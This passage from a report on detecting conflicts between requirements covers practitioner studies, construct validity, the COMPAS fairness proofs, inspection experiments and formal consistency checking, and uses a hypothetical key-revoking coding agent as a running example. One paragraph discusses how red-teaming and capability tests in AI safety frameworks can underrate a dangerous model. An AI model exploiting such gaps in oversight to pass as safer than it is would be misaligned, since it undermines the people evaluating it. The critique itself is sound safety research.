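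Hadar, Zamansky and Berry, in *The Inconsistency between Theory and Practice in Managing Inconsistency in Requirements Engineering*, asked 51 practitioners how they handle inconsistent requirements, 24 in interviews and 27 by questionnaire. Some said they would ask whoever wrote the requirements, and the argument depends on this response. But the usual answer was to fix an inconsistency as soon as they found it, and participants spoke of feeling shame, guilt and anger about inconsistencies. People who are ashamed of an inconsistency and can edit the document have a motive to repair it quietly. The study recorded attitudes, so it can't show how many would do this.

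A definition can also resolve a contradiction silently even when it is openly stated. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between mathematical definitions of fairness means choosing between values, and that the mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects most.

The best remedy is probably a stricter standard for an honest attempt, in which the drafter lists every choice the text did not dictate and someone with authority over the requirements reads the list. The board would then read a list that includes the advance approval of all revocations, as one line among perhaps thirty. A company can also have two people draft the same procedure separately, because wherever their drafts differ, the text probably left something open. Two engineers from the same team may well make the same unstated choice, so the second drafter should come from another team.

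With these precautions, the argument supports a weaker but more believable claim. If a set of requirements has no acceptable resolution, a drafter who lists every choice they make will either stop or list one that the people responsible would reject.

### Where the blame falls

Even if the draft does stop, the requirements may still be sound, because the problem may lie in an assumption the drafter added. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. An astronomer who predicts what a telescope will show relies on assumptions about lenses and the atmosphere as well as on a theory of the planets. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the astronomer cannot tell which from the failure alone.

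Requirements engineers have a formula for the places where a fault can lie. Zamansky, Hadar and Berry (2016), in *Reasoning about Inconsistency in RE*, recommend the Zave–Jackson validation formula, which separates the requirements R, the specification S of what the system will do, and the assumptions D about the domain:

D, S ⊢ R

The domain assumptions (D) and the specification (S) together should prove that the requirements (R) hold. If they don't, the drafter may have written a poor S, relied on a false or incomplete D, or received an R that no S can satisfy. Hadar and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, which prevents collisions only if all drivers obey red lights. Not all drivers do, but engineers accept the assumption because a traffic light cannot make drivers stop. The practitioners in their study never used the concept of a domain assumption, although some blamed inconsistencies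 on incorrect descriptions of the real world. Without that concept, it is easy to blame a requirement for a fault in D.

People who write a requirement can exploit the same uncertainty. Nuseibeh and colleagues observe that "inconsistency is deniable". When they reported inconsistencies to developers, the replies included "that's not inconsistent because you've assumed…" and "oh, your model's wrong". Some developers were only trying to save face, while other denials led to a useful discussion and a better model. Nuseibeh and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell which kind of debate has begun.

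A practical way to settle such a debate is to vary the assumptions and see whether the clash survives:

1. List every fact, reading and choice of means that the draft relies on and the requirements do not state.
2. Beside each, write the alternatives that an informed person could reasonably hold, or that the organisation could realistically bring about.
3. Check for the clash under each combination.

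If the clash survives every combination, the requirements are at fault. If it appears only under some, the drafter should report which ones.

The leaked-key draft has at least five such assumptions, each with two options. Three are the ambiguities about advance approval, the word "irreversible" and the start of the 10 seconds. The other two are factual assumptions about whether the provider lets customers suspend a key and whether reviewers take four minutes or, with someone always at the screen, eight seconds.

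That makes 32 combinations, and R1 and R2 conflict in two of them. In both, approval is case by case, the loss of the key counts as irreversible, the provider offers no suspension and the reviewers are slow. Changing any one of these four assumptions would end the conflict, so the two rules don't cause it by themselves. The count doesn't show that the conflict is unlikely, because it ignores how probable each combination is, and the company's situation may be one of the two.

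The result is different for this pair of rules:

- The agent must revoke every leaked key within 10 seconds of the leak.
- A reviewer must study each leak for at least a minute before the agent revokes the key.

Once a key leaks, an agent can't obey both rules, even with a different provider, different staffing or a different interpretation. The rules conflict but don't contradict each other, because an agent can obey both as long as nothing leaks. The fault is still in the rules, and the company has to rewrite one of them.

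Nuseibeh and colleagues describe a NASA case in which the clash depended on critical sequences that nobody had written yet. A deep-space probe had a main processor and a backup, and the fault-handling logic waited three seconds before it treated an operation as complete. If a fault occurred within three seconds of the end of a critical sequence, the main processor would repeat the last section. The backup was supposed to do the same, but by then it had already suspended itself. A sequence with a delay at its end would avoid the problem, so the analysts recommended repeating the analysis once the sequences were written.

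The test can require many checks, since ten assumptions with two options each give 1,024 combinations. Varying one assumption at a time takes fewer checks but misses a contradiction that appears only when two change together. Nuseibeh and colleagues similarly note that a set of documents can be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair is consistent. The test also covers only the assumptions someone thought to list, and people may disagree about which alternatives are reasonable. Still, people in a meeting are more likely to make progress on whether a reviewer can answer in eight seconds than on whether the policy contradicts itself.

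### Proxies that create or hide a clash

Drafters often assume, without noticing, that a number they can measure stands for the thing they care about. Nobody can observe risk or a patient's need for care directly, so people have to infer them from something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach call such things unobservable constructs. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting measurement is as a measure of the construct.

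A poor proxy can create a conflict between compatible requirements. Suppose a health system adopts two rules for a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex illnesses. The programme must enrol the patients with the greatest needs, and patients with equal needs must have an equal chance of a place, whatever their race. The rules are compatible because ranking patients by need treats those with equal needs equally.

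But many of the models that American health systems use for this purpose measure need by cost. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. A hospital that strictly follows such a model breaks the second rule while trying to follow the first. An auditor might then report that the rules conflict, although they do so only if "need" means "cost".

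The same proxy can also hide the problem. If the auditor also measures need by cost, patients with equal "needs" get equal treatment, and both tests pass. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about COMPAS, a tool used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which could reassure people even though arrests are a poor measure of crime.

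Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The leaked-key company might use a log entry marked "approved" as its proxy for a human's approval, and it could then ask:

| Aspect of validity | General question | Question about the approval log |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Did one reviewer really approve 400 revocations in an hour? |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | Does an entry show that the reviewer read the case? |
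| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | Would an expert with plenty of time approve the same cases? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Does the approval rate mostly follow how busy the shift is? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | Do approved revocations cause fewer outages than unapproved ones? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Do approvals get less careful late in a night shift? |
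| Consequential | What happens when people start using it? | Do reviewers click faster once managers track their speed? |

These aspects are matters of degree, so the company will not get a simple yes or no. Reliability is a separate property: whether a measurement stays the same when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness. If the company used a measure that unstable, two of its requirements might clash in one quarter and agree in the next, even though nothing it was measuring had changed.

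*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies, mainly using the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. Kasirzadeh treats the framework as a measurement model in which the construct is catastrophic risk and the observations include capability tests and red-teaming, where testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The company used these observations to assign each model a safety level. The framework gave "thousands of deaths" as an example of a catastrophe's scale, and Kasirzadeh objects that such figures lacked a rigorous justification. Red-teaming also depends on the testers' skill, so a dangerous model might be assigned too low a level.

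Kasirzadeh adds that the framework looked at models individually, although several models that each fall below the threshold might exceed it together. Although a critic might say otherwise, a policy like this doesn't contradict its own aim by the definitions used here, because a company could stay below every threshold and also prevent catastrophe. But staying below the thresholds doesn't guarantee that catastrophe is prevented, which is a weakness in content validity. The same check is worth making in the disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's later frameworks. The instruments need checking too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's categories to examine AI models that act as judges in evaluations.

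### Could analysis do better?

If a clash follows from the requirements and the facts, a mathematician may be able to prove it without anyone writing a procedure. The best example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct, but they used different measures of fairness.

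Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both kinds of equality are out of reach when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
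- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

Take a group of N people. The tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them as high-risk. Since these make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, the number of people it flags wrongly is (1 − PPV)/PPV times as large. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

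If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches nobody. Here is an invented example with two groups of 200 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People the tool flags as high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 80 | 32 |
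| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20 of 100, or 20% | 8 of 160, or 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as someone in group B who will not reoffend.

To lower group A's FPR to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80%, the tool could flag only 25 people in that group, 20 of them reoffenders, and would miss 80% of the group's reoffenders. Alternatively, it could flag 64 people in group B, half of them wrongly. Both error rates would then be 20% in both groups, but 80% of flags would be correct in group A and 50% in group B.

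The real figures are less extreme. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and a high-risk rating was right about 59% of the time for white defendants. Holding the PPV at that level for both groups and equalising the false positive rates would mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. If white defendants' error rates applied to everyone instead, the equation implies a PPV of about 70% for Black defendants, 11 percentage points higher than for white defendants. Chouldechova notes that even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates, so people who accept approximate fairness have some room to negotiate.

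Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They ask for three things:

- Calibration: of the people in either group with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance among reoffenders: their average score is the same in both groups.
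- Balance among non-reoffenders: their average score is the same in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three can hold only if the tool could predict perfectly or the base rates are equal. If all three hold approximately, then at least one of those two conditions must also hold approximately.

Despite its name, this "impossibility result" shows a conflict rather than a contradiction, because the conditions can all be met when base rates are equal. They conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

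Analysis clearly beats drafting here in one respect. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to every method of assigning scores, including human judgement, whereas a team that built and tested one tool would learn only that this tool failed, and might reasonably build another. The proof also did not require anyone to write down steps, staff or deadlines.

But the proof did need measurable definitions, because a mathematician can't do much with "the tool must treat both groups fairly". Calibration was already a standard in educational testing, but the public dispute over COMPAS, a tool in actual use, set it against equal error rates. So the fairness results support giving words a measurable meaning, and suggest that the rest of operationalisation is sometimes unnecessary.

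Whether the three conditions conflict for a real tool also depends on the groups' true base rates. Chouldechova warns that the data record observed recidivism, while the quantity of interest is actual reoffending. According to the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch one group's offenders more often, the true base rates may be closer together than the measured ones, or further apart. If the true rates were equal, the three conditions would be compatible for a tool that predicted actual crimes.

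Someone relying on analysis alone would have had a similar problem with the leaked key, because the proof needs two facts that the engineer asked about only because she couldn't write her procedure without them. Analysis is likely to work better when the relevant facts are few and well known, as in the COMPAS dispute, and drafting when the contradiction depends on facts nobody has thought to collect. Engineering experiments on requirements inspection offer some evidence about how much drafting adds to careful reading.

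Neither method can determine which of the two measures of fairness to use. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the parties to the COMPAS dispute held different theoretical understandings of fairness, and so were arguing about values from the start. On this view, "fair" is ambiguous, and a drafter can remove the conflict by picking one reading. People who hold the other reading then have good reason to complain that the drafter settled the dispute without saying so.

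### Living with a known conflict

Nuseibeh and colleagues argue that software teams should often tolerate inconsistency, because forcing everything to agree can commit a project to decisions too early and exclude some people's views. They use "inconsistency" broadly, for any case in which documents break a relationship that should hold between them. They describe four alternatives to resolving an inconsistency. Developers can ignore it if a repair would take more effort than the risk justifies, defer it until they know more, circumvent it by changing the consistency rule or making an exception, or ameliorate it by reducing the harm without removing the cause.

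Nuseibeh and colleagues describe a NASA specification that ran to about 300 pages, and a typical review of it might raise several hundred issues. A flowchart in it no longer matched the text it illustrated. Updating the documents was expensive, so the developers kept the flowchart as an overview and added a note that the text was definitive wherever the two disagreed. Nuseibeh and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is most dangerous when nobody has detected it. This is a good argument for drafting even if a company never fixes the conflicts it finds, because it can't weigh the risk of a conflict it doesn't know about.

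Their own best counterexample is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. It reused much of the software of its predecessor, Ariane 4. One safety requirement was that the software handle every exception, meaning every error that interrupts a calculation. To meet memory and performance requirements, the developers had switched off the handling of some of these errors, including one that would occur if a certain number grew too large. They analysed the risk carefully and concluded, correctly, that this would never happen on Ariane 4. Nobody repeated the analysis for Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory, and the number did grow too large.

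Nuseibeh and colleagues defend the original decision as right for Ariane 4, and blame the lack of any tool to signal that the risk needed another look. That seems fair, but it means that tolerating an inconsistency takes more work than it first appears, since somebody has to keep checking the facts that justified it. Removing an inconsistency does not entirely avoid this work, because a resolved inconsistency might not stay resolved as a specification changes (Easterbrook and Nuseibeh, 1996, *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management*).

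Practitioners are often reluctant to tolerate inconsistencies. In Hadar and colleagues' study, only 10 of the 24 strategies that participants offered included any toleration, temporary or permanent. The researchers then asked about an inconsistency that mattered only in rare cases and would be costly to fix. Many participants accepted tolerating it, some immediately and others reluctantly. One senior developer first insisted that "no one would ever agree to live with it", but after a pause said that people would ignore a minor problem. Many also stressed the need to document any inconsistency they tolerated.

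Besides documenting a conflict between safety requirements, the company has to tell the agent which rule to break and name a person responsible for the decision. The record should also list the events that would reopen the decision. For the leaked key, these include the provider starting to offer key suspension and the company giving the agent access to the payment service. The second matters because the decision to tolerate the conflict may have assumed that a wrongly revoked key would only inconvenience a few developers.

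### Agreements left vague on purpose

A group may also have good reasons not to look for the conflict. A board whose members disagree about approval might still adopt R1 unanimously, as long as nobody asks whether advance approval counts. If the engineer makes the board answer that question before the vote, the company could end up with no approval rule.

Defenders of this kind of vagueness can find some support in Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Sunstein describes how people in legal disputes settle cases without agreeing on fundamental principles. They agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and offer no deeper theory than the case requires. Sunstein regards this as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect. Stix and Maas apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They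 propose that scholars who worry mainly about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different outlooks.

But Sunstein's agreements are vague about principles and definite about particulars, while the board's agreement is the reverse. When Sunstein's disputants disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular, which is roughly what a drafter does. The engineer could ask the board about specific cases without asking it to define "approval". Perhaps every member would let the agent revoke a test database's key immediately but want a person to check before it revokes the payment service's key. The members can approve the same procedure even if one reasons from the cost of an outage and another from a belief that people should stay in charge of machines.

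This doesn't justify every vague rule. Courts can wait for a dispute and then take months to decide it, but the coding agent has 10 seconds. If the board leaves a case open, the agent's behaviour will settle it, probably according to whatever an engineer typed into the configuration file. A list of agreed cases also has limits. When the company starts storing a kind of key that isn't on the list, the board will have to meet again, and its members' different reasons may now lead them to different answers.

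## Test cases and formal models in requirements engineering

Software engineers have run controlled experiments on whether people find more defects in a requirements document when they write something while reading it. The researchers usually plant defects in the document beforehand, so they know that a planted contradiction was there before anyone drafted anything. They can then measure whether readers who draft find it more often than readers who only read.

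Engineers have also translated requirements into logic and had programs search the result for clashes. The evidence for that method comes from case studies.

### Reading as a tester

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document as someone who will later have to use it. One reads as a tester and writes test cases, another as a designer and sketches a high-level design, and a third as a user and writes a user's manual. Basili, Green and colleagues tested the technique on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996).

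The tester answers five questions while writing tests for each requirement. One is whether there is another requirement for which the tester would "generate a similar test case but would get a contradictory result", which amounts to searching for a witness situation. Other questions help the tester find other defects. If the tester lacks the information to write a test, the requirement probably has a gap, and if a programmer might read it differently, it is ambiguous.

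Each developer first reviewed two documents using NASA's usual technique, which relied on a list of concerns built up over the years. Two days later, each learned one of the three perspectives and used it to review two more documents. Two of the four documents described ordinary systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and the other two came from NASA's flight dynamics work. The cash machine document had 29 planted defects in 17 pages. Half the developers read it with the usual technique and the garage document with the new one, and the other half did the reverse, so neither technique was used only on the easier document. Two graders marked each review without knowing which technique the developer had used.

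With only 12 to 14 developers available for two days, the researchers couldn't form enough real teams. Instead they combined the reports of three people who had worked alone, and counted a defect as found if any of the three had found it. They then averaged over every possible team:

| Run and documents | Usual technique | Perspective-based reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 pilot, ordinary systems | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
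| 1994 pilot, NASA systems | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995 run, ordinary systems | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995 run, NASA systems | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

The p-values come from a permutation test, in which the researchers reassigned developers between the two groups in every possible way and recalculated the new technique's advantage each time. For the ordinary systems in 1995, there were 3,003 possible assignments, and the actual one gave the second-largest advantage. Such a high ranking would be very unlikely if the groups' working methods had no effect on the results.

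All the developers used the usual technique on Monday and the new one on Wednesday, so some of the improvement may be due to practice on Monday's documents. Basili and colleagues chose this order because they expected people who had learned the new technique to go on using it, and they acknowledge that the design cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the technique. The timetable also favoured the new technique on the ordinary documents, which the developers read second on Monday and first on Wednesday. A control group that used the usual technique on both days would have shown how much they improved without the new technique, but the volunteers were giving up two days of work partly in return for training.

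The average developer working alone also did better on the ordinary systems in 1995, finding 32% of the defects instead of 25%. On the NASA documents the individual gain was small and not statistically significant. Several developers said they were tempted to go back to their old habits when reading about systems they knew well. So writing tests may help most when the reader doesn't know the subject.

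None of these figures separates contradictions from other defects. However, it is suggestive that after the pilot the researchers found a few unanticipated inconsistencies in their own specifications, although they had prepared them for an experiment on defects.

### Test cases against a checklist

Testers have to write test cases eventually, so in test-case driven inspection they write them while the requirements are still easy to change. Fogelström and Gorschek evaluated this method in *Test-case Driven versus Checklist-based Inspections of Software Requirements* (2007). In their experiment, 21 master's students in Sweden each inspected one four-page document by writing test cases and another by answering a checklist of nine questions.

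| | Group 1, test cases | Group 1, checklist | Group 2, test cases | Group 2, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of major faults found | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Major faults found per hour | 4.58 | 3.58 | 3.39 | 4.65 |
| Share of reports that were false alarms | 51% | 63% | 42% | 62% |

Both groups found a significantly larger share of the major faults by writing test cases than by using the checklist. One group found more faults per hour with test cases and the other with the checklist, but neither difference was significant. Group 2 spent 97 minutes on the test cases and only 54 on the checklist, but a company could use the test cases later.

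Test writing reduced false alarms, but roughly half of what the test writers reported still wasn't a fault. A drafter's claim that two safety rules conflict therefore needs checking before anyone acts on it.

Group 1 used the checklist first and group 2 used it second, so practice can't explain the result as it might in the NASA experiment. But every student wrote test cases for a cash machine and used the checklist on a web shop, so if the faults in the cash machine document were easier to see, test writing would look better than it is. Independent experts compared the two documents and found no major difference in size, complexity or structure, which makes such a bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

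The experiment shows very little about contradictions in particular. Each document contained only two conflicts between requirements, out of 17 faults in one and 19 in the other, and Fogelström and Gorschek do not report results by fault type. A student could have found 39% of the faults in the cash machine document while missing both conflicts. More than half of the faults in the two documents were missing requirements or missing data, so the benefit of writing tests may have come mostly from noticing omissions.

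### Contradictions counted separately

Two Brazilian repetitions of the NASA experiment give better evidence, because the researchers sorted the results by type of defect. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) report in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* that 18 undergraduates at each of two universities inspected the cash machine and garage documents, first with a checklist and then with perspective-based reading. Overall, the average student found 13.8% of the defects with perspective-based reading and 11.7% with the checklist, a difference that was not significant.

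One type of defect, "inconsistent information", covers pairs of sentences that directly contradict each other. The documents contained 14 of these. Since 18 students read each document with each technique, there were 252 chances to find one with either technique. Adding up Fabbri and colleagues' figures for both universities and both documents gives this comparison:

| Type of defect | Number in the documents | Found with checklist, as a share of chances | Found with perspective-based reading, as a share of chances |
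|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent information | 14 | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Ambiguous information | 12 | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| Omission | 26 | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Incorrect fact | 10 | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Extraneous information | 2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 5 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Students who wrote tests, designs or use cases did better on omissions and ambiguities but worse on contradictions, even though they used this technique second, when practice should have helped them.

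This is weak evidence that drafting makes contradictions harder to see. The whole difference comes from the garage document, where checklist readers spotted contradictions 25 times and perspective-based readers 12 times. On the cash machine document, each group spotted contradictions 14 times. The categories also overlap, because the researchers define ambiguous information to include information that is inconsistent with the rest of the document. Perspective-based readers also found more of the 14 different contradictions between them, 12 compared with 10 for checklist readers. Still, these figures bear most directly on the claim, and they give no sign that an individual who drafts is more likely to notice a contradiction.

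The tester's question about contradictory results made no visible difference either. With equal numbers of students taking each perspective, testers spotted contradictions nine times, designers nine times and users eight times. However, the questions for all three perspectives drew on the same list of defect types.

One possible explanation is that testers work through the requirements one at a time. Someone writing a test for requirement 12 soon notices if it lacks a numerical value. To notice that it contradicts requirement 47, they have to remember requirement 47, and writing the test doesn't help much with that. If this is right, a drafter will find clashes more easily when one procedure has to satisfy both rules, as in the leaked-key case, than when each rule gets its own test.

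### Does it matter what the reader writes?

If writing tests were especially good at exposing contradictions, testers should find different defects from other readers. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) looked for such differences among 30 students in Lund, ten for each perspective. Those reading as users wrote use cases, those reading as designers carried out a structured analysis, and those reading as testers divided the possible inputs into classes that the system should treat alike.

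The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones. In each document, ten defects were found by at least one reader from every perspective, and this was by far the largest category. To check whether the experiment was too small to detect a difference, Regnell and colleagues simulated similar inspections and concluded that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences in which defects each perspective finds. Because all 30 students wrote something, the study did not test whether writing is better than only reading.

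Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments on this family of techniques, and the results vary widely. Five favoured the new techniques over ordinary or checklist reading. Of the others, two found no significant advantage, one had mixed results, and one compared two versions of perspective-based reading. In that experiment, readers with more detailed instructions took longer and reported fewer potential defects.

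Several of the nine tested a related technique in which each reader looks for one class of defect, such as inconsistent data types. In the first, at the University of Maryland, these readers found more of the defects they were looking for than other readers did, and about as many of the rest. A repetition with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies gave the same result, but one with 30 students in Bari did not. If the effect is real, a company worried about contradictions would do better to assign someone to look for them than to hope that a test writer finds them.

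Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments quantitatively and found no clear benefit. Teams using perspective-based reading did better than teams reading without a set method, but worse than teams using checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias. The checklist comparison is more informative for the drafting argument, because a checklist also gives readers questions to answer but doesn't require them to produce anything. Much of perspective-based reading's advantage over unguided reading may come from the questions.

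The engineer exposed the leaked-key conflict by asking other people for facts that the rules didn't state. None of these experiments included that step. The students and developers were looking for defects in a document, and their instructions didn't tell them to ask anyone for missing facts. So the experiments test whether drafting makes people read more carefully, but not whether it makes them collect facts missing from the document.

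### From sentences to formulas

A document with 300 requirements has 44,850 pairs of requirements, and no reader will compare them all. A program can, if someone first translates the requirements into logic. Suppose the leaked-key company adds two harmless rules to its policy, so that there are four:

- A leaked key must be revoked within 10 seconds.
- The agent must not revoke a key without approval.
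- The agent must log every revocation.
- The agent must alert a reviewer to every leak.

The work then has four steps.

1. Translate. The first rule becomes "always (leak → revoke within 10 seconds)" and the second "always (revoke → approved)". The other two become similar formulas about logs and alerts. The translator also records who controls what: the agent controls revocations, logs and alerts, while the environment controls leaks and approvals.
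2. Check consistency. The program looks for any sequence of events that satisfies all four formulas. It finds one immediately, in which no key ever leaks, so the rules do not contradict each other.
3. Check realisability, meaning whether the agent has a strategy that works whatever the environment does. It has none, because the environment can leak a key and withhold approval for 10 seconds.
4. Find the failing subset. The program removes one rule at a time and repeats the third step. Without the logging rule the set still fails, so that rule isn't needed for the clash and stays out, and the same goes for the alert rule. Without the revocation rule the agent can succeed by never revoking anything, so the program puts that rule back. It puts the approval rule back too, because without it the agent can revoke every leaked key at once.

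The check then returns two of the four rules, along with the sequence of events in which they can't both be followed. This is much more useful than a message that the policy has failed, and for a policy with 300 rules it could save weeks of argument. A document can contain several clashes, so its writers have to rerun the check after each repair.

The first step can introduce errors that the later steps won't reveal. If the translator reverses the second formula and writes "always (approved → revoke)", an agent that immediately revokes every leaked or approved key satisfies every formula, and the program reports no problem. A translator can also introduce a clash, for example by turning R2's "stop the leak" into "revoke the key". And a program that treats "less than 10 seconds have passed" and "more than 60 seconds have passed" as unrelated statements may report a clash in an impossible situation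 where both are true.

Some tools reduce these risks by restricting the language. Engineers using FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, write requirements in a limited form of English with set places for the condition, component, timing and response. FRET translates these sentences into temporal logic, and can check whether they are realisable and identify a subset that conflicts. Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues also translate requirements through fixed patterns, then check their consistency with Z3, a general-purpose solver. An engineer filling in a pattern will notice a missing piece before any program runs.

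Case studies suggest that translating requirements into a formal model and checking that model automatically tend to find different problems. In NASA's work on the Space Station's fault-handling requirements, the translation exposed ambiguities in the English. An automated check then showed that some conditions that should have been mutually exclusive could hold at the same time.

### Overlaps and missing cases

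The second kind of finding is easiest to see in requirements that engineers have written as tables. The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which US Navy researchers developed in the 1970s, uses tables that state which value an output must take under which conditions. If a row lists the conditions c₁ to cₙ, a program can check two things:

- Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, so every situation has an entry.
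- Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true for two different entries, so no situation has more than one.

Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw illustrate the method with a system that adds coolant to a reactor when water pressure falls too low, unless the operator has blocked injection. A careless first draft might have two rules, "inject coolant when the pressure is too low" and "do not inject when the operator has blocked injection". If the pressure is low and the operator has blocked injection, both rules apply, so disjointness fails and the draft contains, in this report's terms, a conflict. If the pressure is normal and nobody has blocked injection, neither rule applies, so coverage fails and the draft contains a gap.

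In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), Heitmeyer and colleagues report two experiments on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy aircraft. Their program found significant conflicts and gaps in the specification, although two independent teams had already checked it systematically. This is good evidence that careful readers miss such errors.

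The A-7 case gives less support to the claim that drafting exposes errors. Engineers had already made the requirements precise by putting them in tables, and two review teams read those tables but missed the errors. The precise format made the errors detectable, but they were found only when a program checked every combination.

Searching by hand is also expensive. Reviewers used SCR tables to certify safety-critical parts of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Canada, at a cost of several million dollars. David Parnas, a pioneer of the method, complained that the reviewers spent "too much of their time and energy" on simple checks that were not specific to nuclear safety. These checks distracted them from harder questions more relevant to safety.

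These checks compare entries in a table without using information about the system's purpose. They would find nothing wrong with R1 and R2 unless someone had written down that revocation is permanent. In the SCR method, engineers can record such facts in NAT, the part of the model that describes what physical laws and the system's surroundings allow. The program can use the facts recorded there but can't identify any that the engineers left out.

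An overlap between the conditions for two actions can be a conflict or a gap, depending on what the specification means. TCAS II is a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and its sensitivity level determines how much airspace around the aircraft it protects. In an early version of its specification, Heimdahl and Leveson found that identical conditions allowed the system to move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. According to *Deterministic transitions*, a slide from later work on the same specification, an exhaustive check for such overlaps found this one again. If the specification means that the system must make each move whenever its conditions are true, the overlap is a conflict, because the system can't be at two levels at once. If it means only that the system may make each move, the overlap is a gap, because the specification leaves open which level to choose. Either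 way, a programmer would have had to pick a level, quite possibly without telling anyone. Neither method could determine which meaning was intended.

A program that finds no contradiction in a set of requirements has not necessarily shown that there is none. Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, tried their checker on 160 requirements tables. It detected inconsistencies, but could not confirm within two hours that consistent tables were consistent. One situation in which the requirements conflict is enough to prove a contradiction, but proving that there are none means ruling out every situation over an unlimited stretch of time. A company that receives a report of "no conflicts found" should ask whether the program finished or ran out of time.

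### Proving every "shall"

Engineers traditionally write requirements as sentences with the word "shall", such as "the system shall sound an alarm if the pressure falls". In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues tested how far they could apply formal methods to several hundred such sentences describing the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which selects the navigation source that steers the aircraft. No aircraft used the system, but the researchers had made it typical in size and complexity.

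They described the system in two ways. The first was a model of what it does at each step, written in a formal language that pilots and engineers could read. The second was the list of "shall" sentences, each translated by hand into a formula. They then used programs to try to prove that the model satisfied each formula.

Miller and colleagues found numerous errors in both the model and the original requirements. A failed proof could mean that the model is wrong, that the requirement is wrong, or that the translator misread the requirement, so a person has to decide which it is in each case. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, though it is milder here because the program can often supply the exact sequence of events that breaks the requirement.

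A failed proof shows that one requirement disagrees with the model, not that two requirements contradict each other. If every proof succeeds, however, the requirements are free of contradiction, because the model is a case in which all the formulas hold. If the model also handles every possible input as it arrives, the requirements are realisable as well. A team that wants to know whether its safety rules are coherent can therefore try to build a small model that obeys them all. Building one would show that the rules are consistent, which a two-hour search that finds no conflicts cannot do.

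The model has to do something useful, however, so the team also needs formulas for what the system is supposed to achieve.

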